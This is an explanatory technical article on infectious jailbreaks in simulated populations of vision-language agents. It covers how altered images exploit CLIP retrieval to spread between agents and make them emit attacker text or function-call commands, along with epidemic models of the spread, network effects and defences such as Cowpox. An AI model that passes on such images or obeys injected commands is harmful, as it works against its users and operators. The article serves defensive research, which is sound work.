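# Testing jailbreak defences for groups of vision-language agents with open models and simulated traces

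## Vision-language agents, jailbreaks and the standard test system

A vision-language model (VLM) takes text and images and produces text. For example, a user can show it a screenshot and ask which button to press. Developers turn a VLM into an agent by giving it a role, a memory and the ability to act or send messages. Several agents that exchange messages, images or tool results form a multi-agent system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, describes agents that work together to finish complex tasks on their own. According to the brief, the main risk is that hostile input, or an error that compounds over many steps, leads an agent to take consequential actions outside the scope of its deployment.

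A hostile image can spread through a population of vision-language agents when one agent stores it and later shows it to another, which stores it too. Researchers test defences against this mostly on populations that they run themselves, using open models. An open model is one whose weights (its numerical parameters) anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer has published the training data. In a live run, the defence acts while the agents interact, so it changes what happens next. In a replay, the defence evaluates a trace, a fixed record of who sent what to whom, which images the agents retrieved, and what they answered or did. The defence's output cannot change the events in the trace.

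### Jailbreaks, injected instructions and infection

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output that its safety training or operator forbids. In the simplest case, one user asks one model for something, the model refuses, and the user finds another way of asking that works. In *JailbreakZoo*, a survey of these attacks, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out that every VLM contains a language model and can inherit its weaknesses, and that the image input gives attackers another route. A model that refuses a written request may comply when the same request arrives as an image, because safety training has focused on text.

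When an agent reads web pages, emails or files for a user, hostile text can come from a stranger and harm the user. This is usually called prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines it as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, planting instructions in the conversation. The glossary entry *prompt injection* from NIST, the US standards institute, instead defines it by trust, as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than bare commands.

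Sources disagree on how to distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections. The NIST definition comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). In a blog post of the same title about an earlier edition, the programmer Willison objected that NIST had wrongly classed jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, by Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), applies "jailbreak" to a case in which a user asks a shopping assistant to put twenty apples in the cart and an attacker's interference makes it add ten bananas. Most readers would call this an injection, since nobody wanted forbidden content.

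An infectious jailbreak is a jailbreak that a subverted agent passes on to other agents without further help from the attacker. Like an injection, it reaches each new agent inside material that the agent takes in while doing its job, but it then has the effect of a jailbreak. An attacker who subverts agents one at a time, one per round of conversation, needs at least as many rounds as there are agents. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Agent Smith*, the paper that introduced the idea, that with an infectious jailbreak the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the population. They also tried two ordinary injections in the same population of 256 agents, one with commands written into a picture and one with commands in text, and neither infected any agents.

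### One round of conversation

Gu and colleagues built their population as a proof of concept, and it has become the standard test system for this problem. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) both used it to test their defences.

An agent in this system has four parts. A VLM writes all its text. By default, this is the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. A chat history holds recent pairs of questions and answers, usually the last three. An album holds recent images, usually ten, and a retrieval module picks one for the agent to talk about. Since all the agents normally run the same VLM, they differ only in their chat histories, their albums and a role description that the software pastes into the prompt. Gu and colleagues drew the character traits and the pictures from data on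 the video game *Animal Crossing*. The characters include snooty frogs and lazy deer, and the pictures show items such as kitchen islands and kimono stands.

Mao and colleagues list the usual components of an agent as a core model, planning, tools and memory. The standard test agent has no tools, and its planning amounts to choosing a picture. It has no task either. A round of its life goes like this:

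1. The software splits the population at random into questioners and answerers and pairs each questioner with one answerer. A population of 256 therefore holds 128 chats per round.
2. The questioner's VLM writes a plan. From its role, its chat history and a list of the album's contents, it names an image to discuss.
3. The retrieval module compares the plan with every image in the album and returns the best match.
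4. The questioner's VLM takes that image, along with the role and the history, and writes a question about it.
5. The answerer receives the image and the question. Its VLM writes an answer, drawing on its own role and history.
6. Both agents add the question and the answer to their chat histories, but only the answerer adds the image to its album. Where a memory is already full, the oldest item drops out.

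The attack depends on step 3. The module uses CLIP, an open model with one encoder for text and one for images, which turn both into vectors of length one in a shared space. For a plan $P$ and an album $B$ it returns

$$V = \arg\max_{V' \in B}\ \mathrm{Enc}_{\text{text}}(P) \cdot \mathrm{Enc}_{\text{image}}(V'),$$

that is, the image whose vector points most nearly the same way as the plan's. A plan may name the grand piano, but nothing obliges the module to return the grand piano. If some other picture scores higher, that picture goes to the answerer.

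In one harmless chat that Gu and colleagues print, Arvene, a lion that likes music, talks with Omarquy, a lazy deer. Arvene's album includes pictures of a red carpet, a claw-foot tub, a grand piano and a hanging terrarium. Arvene plans to use the terrarium picture, and the module retrieves it. Arvene asks what the plant in the hanging planter is, and Omarquy answers that it is a small potted plant with green leaves. Both agents add the exchange to their histories. The terrarium picture also replaces the oldest picture in Omarquy's album, while Arvene keeps its own copy.

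Now suppose that in the next round Omarquy is drawn as a questioner and paired with a third agent. Omarquy has ten pictures to choose from. If its plan leads it to choose the terrarium, the third agent gets a copy. If not, Omarquy keeps the terrarium until ten newer pictures have arrived, which takes about twenty rounds on average, because an agent receives a picture only when it answers. Ordinary images therefore spread and disappear by chance.

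Suppose the terrarium is replaced by an attack image, which an attacker has altered so that agents retrieve it, pass it on and produce the attacker's chosen output. In the ideal case, the module returns this image whatever the plan is, and both questioner and answerer write the attacker's text. After round one, Arvene and Omarquy both hold the image. It moves only from questioner to answerer, so after round two there may be four holders if the draw makes both of them questioners and pairs each with an agent that lacks the image. There may still be only two if they are paired with each other or are both answerers.

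Real attack images fall short of this ideal. An agent that has the image in its memory is a carrier, whether or not it misbehaves, and Gu and colleagues count it as infected only if it also produces the attacker's text. The gap can be wide. In some of their runs with very slight alterations, the image kept moving briskly from album to album while few of the carriers wrote what the attacker wanted. (From the chances that a carrier misbehaves, passes the image on or loses it, the same authors derive an equation for the spread.)

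The attacker's text can be a command instead of an insult or a threat. Gu and colleagues also used a string in the format of a function call, which the software around an agent parses and executes. Almost all the agents came to produce it. The function was a placeholder that printed a line on the screen, so the experiment shows that agents issued a command but does not show what damage a command could do.

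### What attacker and defender can reach

Wu and colleagues call the first compromised agent "Patient Zero" and suggest that an attacker might create it by adding their own agent to an open network of agents. The attacker can read that agent's memory and place an image in it, but has no access to any other agent.

This restricts the attacker less than it seems to, because in the same threat model the attacker knows which VLM the system uses and has the exact parameters of the retrieval encoder. Every agent runs those same two models, so the attacker lacks only the other agents' roles, histories and albums, and control over which agents meet. To test the attack without that knowledge, Gu and colleagues prepared attack images using chat records from one population and released them in another, whose agents had different roles. They also ran a mixed population, half on LLaVA-1.5 and half on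 a second open VLM, InstructBLIP, and the infection still reached nearly all the agents. But they had prepared that image against both models, so the mixed run doesn't show how well an attack would work against a model the attacker couldn't inspect.

Researchers disagree more about the defender. Wu and colleagues imagine a network of perhaps millions of agents on phones and vehicles, most of them outside the defender's control. The defender has full access to a very small number of agents, including their VLMs and retrieval modules, and must use them to protect the rest. In Ma and colleagues' paper, the defender works at every agent but can access only its chat history and album. They say this requires no access to the VLM or the retrieval module. Their method doesn't need the weights, but it does run both components again each time an agent rehearses a future conversation with itself, which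 it does under several invented personas. The method also needs thresholds from a population known to be clean.

The two designs suit different owners. A company that operates all the agents on a platform could install something like Ma and colleagues' method, but a participant with a few agents in someone else's network could not.

### Where a defence can act

A developer can build a defence into the model itself. Jin and colleagues give the example of DRESS, which trains a VLM on critiques of its answers and suggestions for improving them, both written by a language model. Everyone who runs the improved model benefits, but only someone who can train the model can add this kind of defence.

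A defence can also act on the input. *BlueSuffix* (2024) cleans each prompt before the VLM receives it. The method is designed to work without knowledge of the model's structure or parameters, make only one attempt per input, and preserve good answers to harmless inputs. This kind of filter can be used with both hosted and downloaded models.

A defence can also check outputs. Jin and colleagues put ECSO in this class. It converts a suspect image into plain text so that the underlying language model's text-based safety training can take effect again.

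Surveys have long sorted defences in roughly this way. Mao and colleagues divide them by timing into input, output and joint defences. Agents that remember and talk to one another add two more places to intervene, one of which is memory. Ma and colleagues' method checks whether the rehearsed conversations keep returning to the same image and the same sort of answer. If so, it treats the agent as infected. It deletes the newest image if the agent's behaviour has just shifted. Otherwise, it searches the album by halves until it has narrowed the source of infection to a group of three or fewer images, and removes that group.

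The other place is the traffic between agents, where Wu and colleagues counter the attack image with an image that spreads the same way. When one of the defender's agents spots a suspicious exchange, it makes a "cure" image that the retrieval module ranks above the attack image and that leads to normal answers. The cure then passes from album to album through ordinary conversation, including to agents the defender has never had access to.

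No real defence fits into just one class. *Cowpox* first uses a language model to inspect outputs, then replaces an image in one agent's memory, and only then relies on messages. It belongs with the message defences because messages are how it protects agents beyond the few the defender controls. What the defender had to control matters most when comparing results, since defending is easier with access to every album than from the edge of the network.

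### Why researchers use open models

The first reason for using open models is access to their internals. The attack images in this literature come from attackers who have the weights of the VLM and the encoder, and the cure in *Cowpox* also requires the defender to work directly with the encoder. Outsiders cannot do either with a closed model. In writing about protecting its browser Atlas, OpenAI lists white-box access to its own models (the ability to look inside them) among the advantages it hopes will keep it ahead of external attackers. An academic group that wants to test against a well-informed attacker therefore needs a model whose internals it can access.

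Downloaded weights also stay the same. OpenAI, by contrast, describes a cycle in which it discovers new attacks and quickly ships countermeasures, which is good for users but makes it harder to repeat an earlier experiment on the same system. To make their results easier to reproduce, Gu and colleagues also used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so chance affects the pairing but not the wording.

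Large simulations are also expensive to run. Each chat between two agents takes three calls to the VLM, for the plan, the question and the answer, or one and a half calls per agent per round. Ma and colleagues ran 128 agents for 64 rounds, which takes about 12,300 calls. They compared three conditions under eight versions of the attack, so the main comparison took nearly 300,000 calls, not counting those that the defences make. With one million agents, as in Gu and colleagues' largest simulation, a single round takes 1.5 million calls. Even with free models, this strains a university budget. Wu and colleagues had all their agents query one shared model partly because they were short of computing power.

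Attacking a hosted service can also breach the provider's terms and may reach other people's data. Researchers can avoid both problems by attacking a private copy of an open model, although the model's licence still applies.

These advantages have kept LLaVA-1.5 in use even though it is now dated. The 2024 experiments used it, and Ma and colleagues still ran their main tests on it in 2026, with three other open VLMs as a check.

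### The five parts of an evaluation

Any test of a defence combines a system, an attack, a defence, a measure and a comparison, and a reader needs to know all five to interpret the result. In Ma and colleagues' main experiment, the system is the population of 128 LLaVA-1.5 agents, each with a history of three exchanges and an album of ten images. The attack is an altered image, with changes either confined to the border or spread thinly over the whole picture. Each type of change is tested at four strengths. The defence is the rehearse-and-delete method.

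They report two infection rates. The current rate is the share of agents showing the attacker's output in a given round, and the cumulative rate is the share that have shown it so far. A population that catches the infection and recovers has a low current rate but a high cumulative one. They also measure how varied the conversations remain, because a defence that made every agent talk about the same safe picture would also lower the infection rate.

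Each rate depends on a judge, a model or rule that decides whether an output counts. Gu and colleagues used the strictest rule available, an exact match with the attacker's text. To check that LLaVA-1.5 does not readily produce such text, they first fed it 574 harmful strings. Only 28 drew a response that broke its safety training, and they chose their targets from the rest. They concede that exact matching probably undercounts, because carriers often wrote something close to the target or added stray words. Studies of single models more often rely on human raters, lists of refusal phrases or another language model, and Mao and colleagues warn that such differences make results hard to compare.

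The baselines are the same attack with no defence and with *Cowpox*. Variety of conversation is also compared with that in a population that nobody attacked. Ma and colleagues' threat model gives the attacker one agent, but unless they note otherwise, their runs begin with four infected agents out of 128, or one in 32. Gu and colleagues' standard runs begin with one in 256. The two papers' figures for round 16 therefore cannot be compared directly, because an infection that starts in eight times the share of agents will have spread further by then whatever the defence does.

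## The mathematics of spread and its assumptions

Gu and colleagues describe the spread of an attack image with one equation. Let $c$ be the share of agents that carry the image at the start of a round. How this share changes depends on $\beta$, the chance that a questioner carrying the image passes it to an answerer that lacks it, and $\gamma$, the chance that a carrier loses the image during a round. A carrier misbehaves with probability $\alpha$, so the infected share is $\alpha c$, but $\alpha$ does not affect the spread.

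### From one round to the next

A population of $N$ agents holds $N/2$ chats per round. In any one chat, the questioner is a carrier with probability $c$, and the answerer lacks the image with probability $1-c$. The chat therefore creates a new carrier with probability $\beta c(1-c)$, and the whole round creates $\frac{N}{2}\beta c(1-c)$ of them on average. Dividing by $N$ turns this into a share of the population, $\beta c(1-c)/2$. The one half is there because the image travels only from questioner to answerer, and only half the agents answer in a given round. Meanwhile a share $\gamma c$ loses the image. So

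$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \frac{\beta c_t(1-c_t)}{2} - \gamma c_t .$$

Treating time as continuous gives the version that Gu and colleagues solve:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c .$$

When carriers are rare, $1-c$ is close to one and the right-hand side is roughly $(\beta/2-\gamma)c$. The outbreak grows if $\beta > 2\gamma$ and dies out if $\beta \le 2\gamma$. A growing outbreak slows as carriers increasingly meet other carriers, and it stops growing when gains equal losses, at $c = 1 - 2\gamma/\beta$. This plateau doesn't depend on how many agents carried the image at the start, and a population that begins above it falls to it.

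Starting from a single carrier, the time to reach a share $c_T$ below the plateau is approximately

$$T = \frac{2}{\beta-2\gamma}\left[\ln N + \ln\frac{c_T(\beta-2\gamma)}{\beta-2\gamma-c_T\beta}\right].$$

The number of rounds a jailbreak takes to spread depends on the population size only through its logarithm. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$, making the population a thousand times larger adds $2\ln 1000$, or about 14 rounds. Gu and colleagues give this figure for an increase from a million agents to a billion.

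### One carrier among 256

In this example, the ideal attack image, with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$, starts in one album out of 256. The table compares both versions of the equation with Gu and colleagues' simulation with LLaVA-1.5 agents, in the setting where chats are short and vary little.

| Round | Recurrence | Continuous solution | Simulation, current rate | Simulation, cumulative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
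| 8 | 9% | 18% | 14% | 23% |
| 16 | 83% | 92% | 91% | 93.75% |
| 24 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 99.6% |

The two versions differ because the continuous one compounds within a round, as if an agent could pass the image on before its own chat finishes. A small outbreak therefore grows by 65% per round in the continuous version, compared with 50% in the recurrence. The test system runs in rounds, so the recurrence describes it better. Under the recurrence, going from a million agents to a billion takes about 17 extra rounds, compared with about 14 in the continuous version.

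It is therefore odd that the simulation is closer to the continuous solution at round 16. Part of the gap comes from counting, since the cumulative rate includes agents that first receive the image during round 16, and the recurrence is already at 90% one round later. Chance probably explains most of the rest. With a single carrier, the first few random draws determine whether the outbreak spreads immediately or stalls, and a good start can put the whole curve a round ahead. In this setting, Gu and colleagues' four versions of the attack produced cumulative rates that were identical to two decimal places at all three rounds. That would be a strange coincidence unless the runs shared one sequence of random pairings, in which case they count as one sample.

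The largest simulated populations make a better test because they began with 16, 128 and 1,024 carriers, always one agent in 1,024, so chance effects in the early rounds average out. At round 22 the current infection rates were 95.03% among 16,384 agents, 96.02% among 131,072 and 96.23% among about a million. The recurrence gives 96.25%, and the continuous solution gives 98.3%. The simulated rates get closer to the recurrence as the population grows, as expected if chance explains the gap between them.

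So the arithmetic is sound, and the attack image came close to the ideal in these runs. The agreement is little evidence of how real agents would behave, since the researchers programmed the random pairing that the equation assumes. It also hardly tests $\gamma$, because an album of ten keeps an image for about twenty rounds, so few carriers had time to lose theirs.

### Moving the threshold

A defence can work by raising $\gamma$, for instance by finding and deleting the attack image. Keep $\beta=1$ and one carrier in 256, and let every agent run a defence that removes the image with a fixed chance each round. The recurrence then gives:

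| Chance of removal per round ($\gamma$) | Early growth per round | Carriers at round 16 | Carriers in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +50% | 83% | 100% |
| 0.2 | +30% | 19% | 60% |
| 0.4 | +10% | 1.7% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 0.6 | −10% | 0.07% | 0% |

The outbreak dies out even if the defence misses the image almost half the time. But a test that stopped at round 16 would make the defence with $\gamma=0.4$ look successful, even though the outbreak would still be growing towards a fifth of the population. Exactly at the threshold, the image disappears slowly. With $\gamma=0.5$ and half the population already carrying the image, about 2% would still carry it after a hundred rounds. A defence can also lower $\beta$. If a filter blocks half of all transfers, a removal chance of 0.25 is enough to reach the threshold.

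These figures assume that every agent runs the defence. If the defence works perfectly on some agents but a share $u$ of the population is unprotected, the outbreak can still grow among the unprotected when $\beta u/2 > \gamma$. Here $\gamma$ is now only the rate at which an ordinary album drops old pictures, about one in twenty per round. With $\beta=1$, the defender has to protect 90% of the population to end the outbreak. Someone who controls only four of 128 agents can't protect that many by cleaning their own albums.

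### A cure that spreads

This is the problem that *Cowpox* tries to solve, by making the cure infectious too. Wu and colleagues sort agents into three states: infected (share $i$), cured (share $h$) and susceptible (share $s = 1-i-h$). A susceptible agent can catch either image. As before, $\beta$ is the chance that an infected questioner infects a susceptible answerer. A cured questioner passes the cure to a susceptible answerer with chance $\delta$ and to an infected one with chance $\epsilon$. An infected questioner wins back a cured answerer with chance $\eta$. Counting chats as before gives

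$$i_{t+1} = i_t + \tfrac12\left[\beta\, i_t s_t - (\epsilon-\eta)\, i_t h_t\right],$$
$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \tfrac12\left[\delta\, h_t s_t + (\epsilon-\eta)\, i_t h_t\right].$$

Their sufficient condition for eradication is $\epsilon > \eta$, meaning that the cure converts infected agents faster than the attack image converts cured ones. If this holds and the cure can reach susceptible agents at all, both terms in the second bracket are positive or zero, and they can't both be zero while any agent remains uncured. The cured share therefore keeps rising until it reaches one and no infected agents remain, however large $\beta$ is.

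The condition describes where the population ends up, which may take many rounds to reach. Under Wu and colleagues' simplification $\delta=\epsilon$, the cured share grows at least as fast as an attack image would in Gu and colleagues' equation with $\beta$ replaced by $\epsilon-\eta$ and the loss term set to zero. If $\epsilon-\eta$ is only 0.1, going from one cured agent in 128 to half the population could take nearly a hundred rounds, and most of Wu and colleagues' runs last 64. The equations also apply only once a cure exists. Before that, the attack image spreads unopposed until it happens to reach one of the defender's agents.

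A more serious problem is that the equations have no term for forgetting. Wu and colleagues assume infinitely long chat histories and a loss rate that tends to zero, but their test agents have short memories. This matters because the cure outranks other pictures only while the agent's history contains the attacker's text. An agent with a clean history is less likely to retrieve the cure, so $\delta$ may be well below $\epsilon$. An agent that drops the cure from its album also becomes susceptible again, which Wu and colleagues observed with small albums.

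The result can fail if agents forget images. Suppose an agent holding either image loses it with probability 0.05 per round, and let $\beta=0.9$, $\delta=0.3$, $\epsilon=0.6$ and $\eta=0.5$. These values are invented, but they satisfy the condition. On its own, the cure settles at two thirds of the population and leaves the rest susceptible. If a few agents then receive the attack image, it gains more agents from the susceptible third than it loses to the cure, and the number of copies grows by about 7% per round. With forgetting, the outcome also depends on how fast each image spreads among agents that have neither.

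Wu and colleagues also treat $\epsilon > \eta$ as equivalent to the cure having a higher average retrieval score than the attack image. This needs more support, because the retrieval module compares scores plan by plan. A cure that scores much higher than the attack image on two plans and slightly lower on three has the higher average but loses most of the comparisons.

### The cost in variety

Ma and colleagues object that even a cure that works does damage. They measure variety by the entropy of the pictures that agents retrieve, a quantity that is high when the choices are spread over many pictures and zero when everyone picks the same one. The population's choices are a mixture of what benign, infected and cured agents retrieve. The entropy of a mixture can't exceed the weighted average of the entropies of its parts plus the entropy of the weights themselves:

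$$E_{\text{all}} \le sE_s + iE_i + hE_h + E(s,i,h).$$

If cured agents nearly always retrieve the cure, $E_h$ is close to zero. As the cure spreads through the population, $h$ approaches one and the other terms vanish, so the variety of the whole population also falls close to zero.

For example, suppose 128 agents hold 64 chats per round. If every chat is about a different picture, the entropy is $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits. If the cure then reaches 90% of agents, the rest choose pictures as freely as before, and nobody is infected, the bound becomes $0.1\times 6$ plus about 0.47 for the mixture, or just over 1 bit. No agent insults anyone, but nearly all are talking about the same picture. An assistant meant to look at new pictures would be of little use in that state.

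Wu and colleagues partly concede this point. They report that their agents tend to settle on one or two cures, which can make conversation monotonous, and suggest occasionally switching off retrieval so that the defender can issue cures made from other pictures.

Ma and colleagues go too far in calling the loss of variety irreversible. Their argument requires nearly every agent to keep the cure permanently, which happens only if agents don't forget, as Wu and colleagues' proof assumes. If a cure stops outranking ordinary pictures once the attacker's text has left the chat history, newer pictures will eventually replace it in the album. Variety would then recover, but the population would become susceptible again, so forgetting weakens Wu and colleagues' guarantee as well as Ma and colleagues' objection.

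Ma and colleagues derive that variety returns to normal under their own method, which deletes the attack image without replacing it. But the derivation assumes that the method stops transmission and cleans infected agents. Both claims are in doubt, and only experiments can settle them.

### What "provable" covers

Gu and colleagues call a defence provable if it achieves $\beta\le 2\gamma$, and Wu and colleagues say that theirs has theoretical guarantees. Both prove that the solution of an equation tends to zero as time goes to infinity, but they don't show that a given defence running on a given VLM has the assumed rates. Researchers have to measure those rates, and a measurement holds for the attack and population they tested.

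The rates are not constant either. In one of Gu and colleagues' failed attacks, the infection climbed and then collapsed because $\alpha$ suddenly dropped, perhaps as the agents' conversations moved away from those the attacker had prepared for. The loss rate $\gamma$ also changes. In an album of two pictures, an image survives about four rounds while only ordinary pictures arrive, so $\gamma$ is about a quarter. With $\beta=1$, the equation then gives a plateau of 50%, but in Gu and colleagues' runs with two-picture albums, the current infection rate passed 90% after about 23 rounds. This is probably because once most questioners carry the attack image, most new arrivals are copies of it, so carriers stop losing it. Using a $\gamma$ measured early in an outbreak therefore underestimates infection rates in the later stages.

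The equations also describe averages over large populations, whereas a real outbreak may begin with one agent. If $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.25$, the system is well above the threshold, but a lone carrier may still lose the image before passing it on. Assuming that carriers spread and lose the image independently, the outbreak dies out in one case out of three. Chance can also help the attacker. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, simulated a false claim spreading among 32 agents and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven of them adopted it. Their threshold is a factor of one, where the factor is roughly the number of further agents that each misled agent misleads ($\beta/2\gamma$ in Gu and colleagues' notation). At a factor of 0.64, well below the threshold, 4.6% of runs still became outbreaks. At 1.20, only 19.6% did. In a small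 population, the odds of an outbreak therefore change gradually around the threshold, and outbreaks can still occur when a defence keeps the factor below one.

### Who meets whom

Random pairing is the assumption deployed systems are most likely to violate. Their agents usually communicate with a fixed set of other agents, and some have many more contacts than others.

The effect of extra contacts depends on how agents use them. In the standard test system, an agent has one chat per round however many others it could meet. Niu and colleagues prove that when each sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its contacts, and agents are equally susceptible, adding contacts does not change the threshold. If each link carries its own traffic instead, as when an agent copies every message to all its colleagues, the factor rises with the number of links. They tested this with six copies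 of the model grok-4.3 on 36 invented tasks. When each agent had two neighbours, one misled agent misled an average of 0.67 others in the first step. With four neighbours the average was 1.33, and with five it was 1.67. About a third of the neighbours adopted the false claim in each case, so more agents were misled because more heard the claim.

An outbreak is harder to stop on a shared message board. Niu and colleagues don't model one, but the same arithmetic applies. If a carrier posts the image every round and $m$ other agents read the post, the outbreak dies out only when $m\beta\le\gamma$. With ten readers, a defence that removes the image half the time must also keep $\beta$ at or below 5%, whereas in the pairwise chat that removal rate was enough for any value of $\beta$.

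Fixed partners can help the defender. Suppose 256 agents form a ring, each talks only to its two neighbours, and they are paired at random each round. The carriers form an unbroken block, which can grow only at its two ends. Each end has a one in four chance of advancing per round, because the agent there must be paired with its neighbour outside the block and must be the one asking. Even an ideal attack image then needs about 500 rounds to reach everyone, compared with about 22 rounds to reach all but one agent under random mixing. The time grows in proportion to the population, rather than to its logarithm as under random mixing.

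Most real networks have shorter paths between their members than a ring does. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of up to 100,000 agents trying to agree on one of two words. The agents followed response rules extracted from four language models. When each agent had only four fixed partners, assigned at random, agreement took up to twelve times as long as when any two agents could meet.

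The threshold may be the wrong measure for a small team. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) covers teams of five language-model agents in several arrangements, including a star around one central agent, a one-way chain and a group in which everyone talks to everyone. Under Niu and colleagues' per-link rule, the factor for the full group is twice that for the star, and the factor for the chain is zero because nothing that leaves an agent can return to it. Yet an attack image placed at the head of the chain could pass down to all five agents. Knowing that an infection will die out in the long run offers little protection to a team that finishes its work in five steps. *From Spark to Fire* fits the infection rates separately for each arrangement, which is sensible because a rate measured in one may not hold in another. *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how private data leaks between agents, reports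 that earlier work found fully connected groups particularly vulnerable.

Hubs are worse for the defender. Suppose one agent in a hundred holds twenty chats per round and the rest hold one. The average is only about 1.2 chats, but hubs are twenty times as likely to meet a carrier and then pass the image on in twenty times as many chats. Spread therefore depends on the average of the squared number of chats divided by the plain average, which is about 4.2. The condition for dying out tightens from $\beta\le 2\gamma$ to roughly $\beta\le 0.48\gamma$. A defence that removes a perfectly contagious image half the time, which is exactly at the threshold under random pairing, would fall far short here.

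Passaro and colleagues similarly looked for the smallest minority that could overturn a convention. They let a population of 10,000 settle on one of two words, then replaced some members with agents that always used the other. On their network with the most pronounced hubs, the median was 16% when they placed these agents at random and 35% when they gave them the least connected positions, while 3% was enough when they placed them at the hubs. For most of the models, conventions were also easier to overturn in networked populations than in populations where anyone could meet anyone, so tests with random mixing can overstate how robust a system is.

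The percentages won't carry over to attack images, because a single chat can deliver an image, while an agent in these simulations changes its word after a run of failed attempts to agree. The committed agents also never recover. The ordering is more likely to hold, since it comes from hubs taking part in more interactions. It should also apply to a spreading cure, so a defender with only a few agents would want them at the hubs. Wu and colleagues' population has no hubs, so we can't tell from their results how much position would matter.

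## Simulated populations of open-model agents

The equations give the conditions under which an outbreak grows, but measuring how often agents pass on an attack image, or how quickly a defence removes it, requires runs with real models. Researchers have published such runs on the standard pairwise-chat system for two defences, the spreading cure of Wu and colleagues and the rehearse-and-delete method of Ma and colleagues. The second, published in May 2026, appears to be the most recent defence tested on that system.

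### Spread without a defence

In 2024, Gu and colleagues ran most of their tests on 256 agents, one of which started with the attack image. The image reached nearly all of them in 24 rounds. An attacker who subverted one agent per round could reach at most 32 agents, an eighth of the total, in 32 rounds. The researchers then changed the system in several ways to see whether any of the changes slowed the spread, and averaged each result over five target texts.

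Longer conversations slowed the attack slightly, by a few rounds at most. In the original setting, agents exchange short phrases. In a harder one, the prompt tells each agent to behave as its character, so the attack image has to work alongside many more kinds of text. For example, a snooty mouse picks a picture of a cushion and explains that it likes to unwind after a long day as the centre of attention. At round 16, the current infection rate was between 81% and 87%, depending on the version of the attack, compared with about 90% in the short chats. By round 24, the rate in the longer conversations had reached about 98%.

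Memory size mattered more, at least for pictures. Shrinking the album made a consistent difference because a smaller album drops the attack image sooner. Lengthening the chat history from three exchanges to fifteen had no consistent effect. The ranges below cover four versions of the attack.

| Album size | Current infection rate at round 16 | Rounds until the current rate reached 90% |
|---|---|---|
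| 2 | 44–56% | 23–24 |
| 6 | 86–90% | 16–18 |
| 10 | 78–90% | 17–18 |

Limiting each agent's album to two pictures delayed the outbreak by about six rounds but didn't stop it, and it leaves the agent with hardly any visual memory to protect. Gu and colleagues suggest that the attack did slightly worse with ten pictures than with six because the attack image competed with more pictures. That may be right, but most of the difference comes from one version of the attack. Their results for what appears to be the same setting also vary by up to seven points between two tables, so a gap this small may be noise.

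Storing or sending a picture often changes it slightly, which can stop a finely tuned alteration from working. Gu and colleagues tested this with random resizing, flipping and compression. The current rate still climbed to around 90%, then fluctuated instead of settling near 100%. But they had prepared the attack image to survive these changes, and they allowed larger alterations than in their other tests. An attacker who didn't expect compression might be much less successful.

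The outbreak also succeeded when every agent ran InstructBLIP. In the largest run, almost all of the roughly one million LLaVA-1.5 agents were producing the attacker's text after 27 to 31 rounds. That run began with 1,024 carriers to save computing power. Under the recurrence, starting from a single carrier would have added about 17 rounds.

Of the changes the researchers tried in this system, only restricting the attacker to very slight alterations was enough to stop the attack. However, the attacker had full knowledge of the models in all of these runs, and the agents did nothing except chat at random.

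### A few guarded agents

Wu and colleagues named their defence Cowpox, after the mild infection that protects people against smallpox. In their main runs, the defender controls four of 128 agents.

A guarded agent chats like any other, but it also uses a language model to check whether its own answers look harmful. It puts each answer into a template picked at random from a pool, so that an attacker can't easily tailor the output to get past one particular wording. In the experiments, the same LLaVA model wrote and checked the answers. It missed some harmful answers, but the attack image reaches a guarded agent repeatedly during an outbreak, and the agent needs to flag only one harmful answer.

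After an alarm, the guarded agent makes a cure in one of two ways. The first alters the attack image until the retrieval module ranks it above the original for an agent whose chat history contains the attacker's text. Wu and colleagues found that this step alone usually stops the image from jailbreaking the VLM, though it isn't designed to do so. They compare this to a model forgetting an old task while learning a new one. The second way starts from an ordinary picture that the guarded agent has seen before, and suits cases where the attack image has no useful content to save. Here the procedure also keeps the picture easy to retrieve by its own caption, so that it still works as a normal picture. In both cases, the cure replaces the attack image in the guarded agent's album.

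One example in the paper follows an agent called Mary, which receives the attack image in round 3 and passes it on in round 4. In round 25 Mary talks to Leanna, an agent that carries the cure. By then Mary's chat history is full of the attacker's text. The cure ranks highest with this kind of history, and here it ranks slightly above the attack image. In round 26 Mary passes on the cure instead.

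Mary's long wait was typical of the population. The table gives the range across four versions of the attack and, for Cowpox, both ways of making a cure. It leaves out round 16, where some published rates contradict each other.

| Measure | No defence | Cowpox, 4 guarded agents of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest current infection rate | 99–100% | 55–78% |
| Current rate at round 50 | 94–99% | 0–3% |
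| Cumulative rate at round 32 | 94–100% | 84–92% |

The defence ended the outbreak only after most of the population had taken part in it, partly because the defender can do nothing until the attack image reaches a guarded agent. Guarded agents are no more likely to receive the image than any others. With the ideal attack image and a single first carrier, about 16% of the population already carries the image by the time there is an even chance that at least one of the four guarded agents has it. The cure then starts in one album, when the attack image is already in about twenty.

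This also explains why extra guarded agents help so much. With sixteen, the even chance comes when only about 4% of agents carry the image. When Wu and colleagues raised the number of guarded agents from one to sixteen, the peak current rate fell from about 100% to about 40% and came earlier. When they kept four guarded agents and enlarged the population from 128 to 512, the peak came later and was higher. Guarding about 3% of agents would therefore be a poor rule to take from the main result, because in a small population that is very few agents, and chance decides when the first of them meets the attack.

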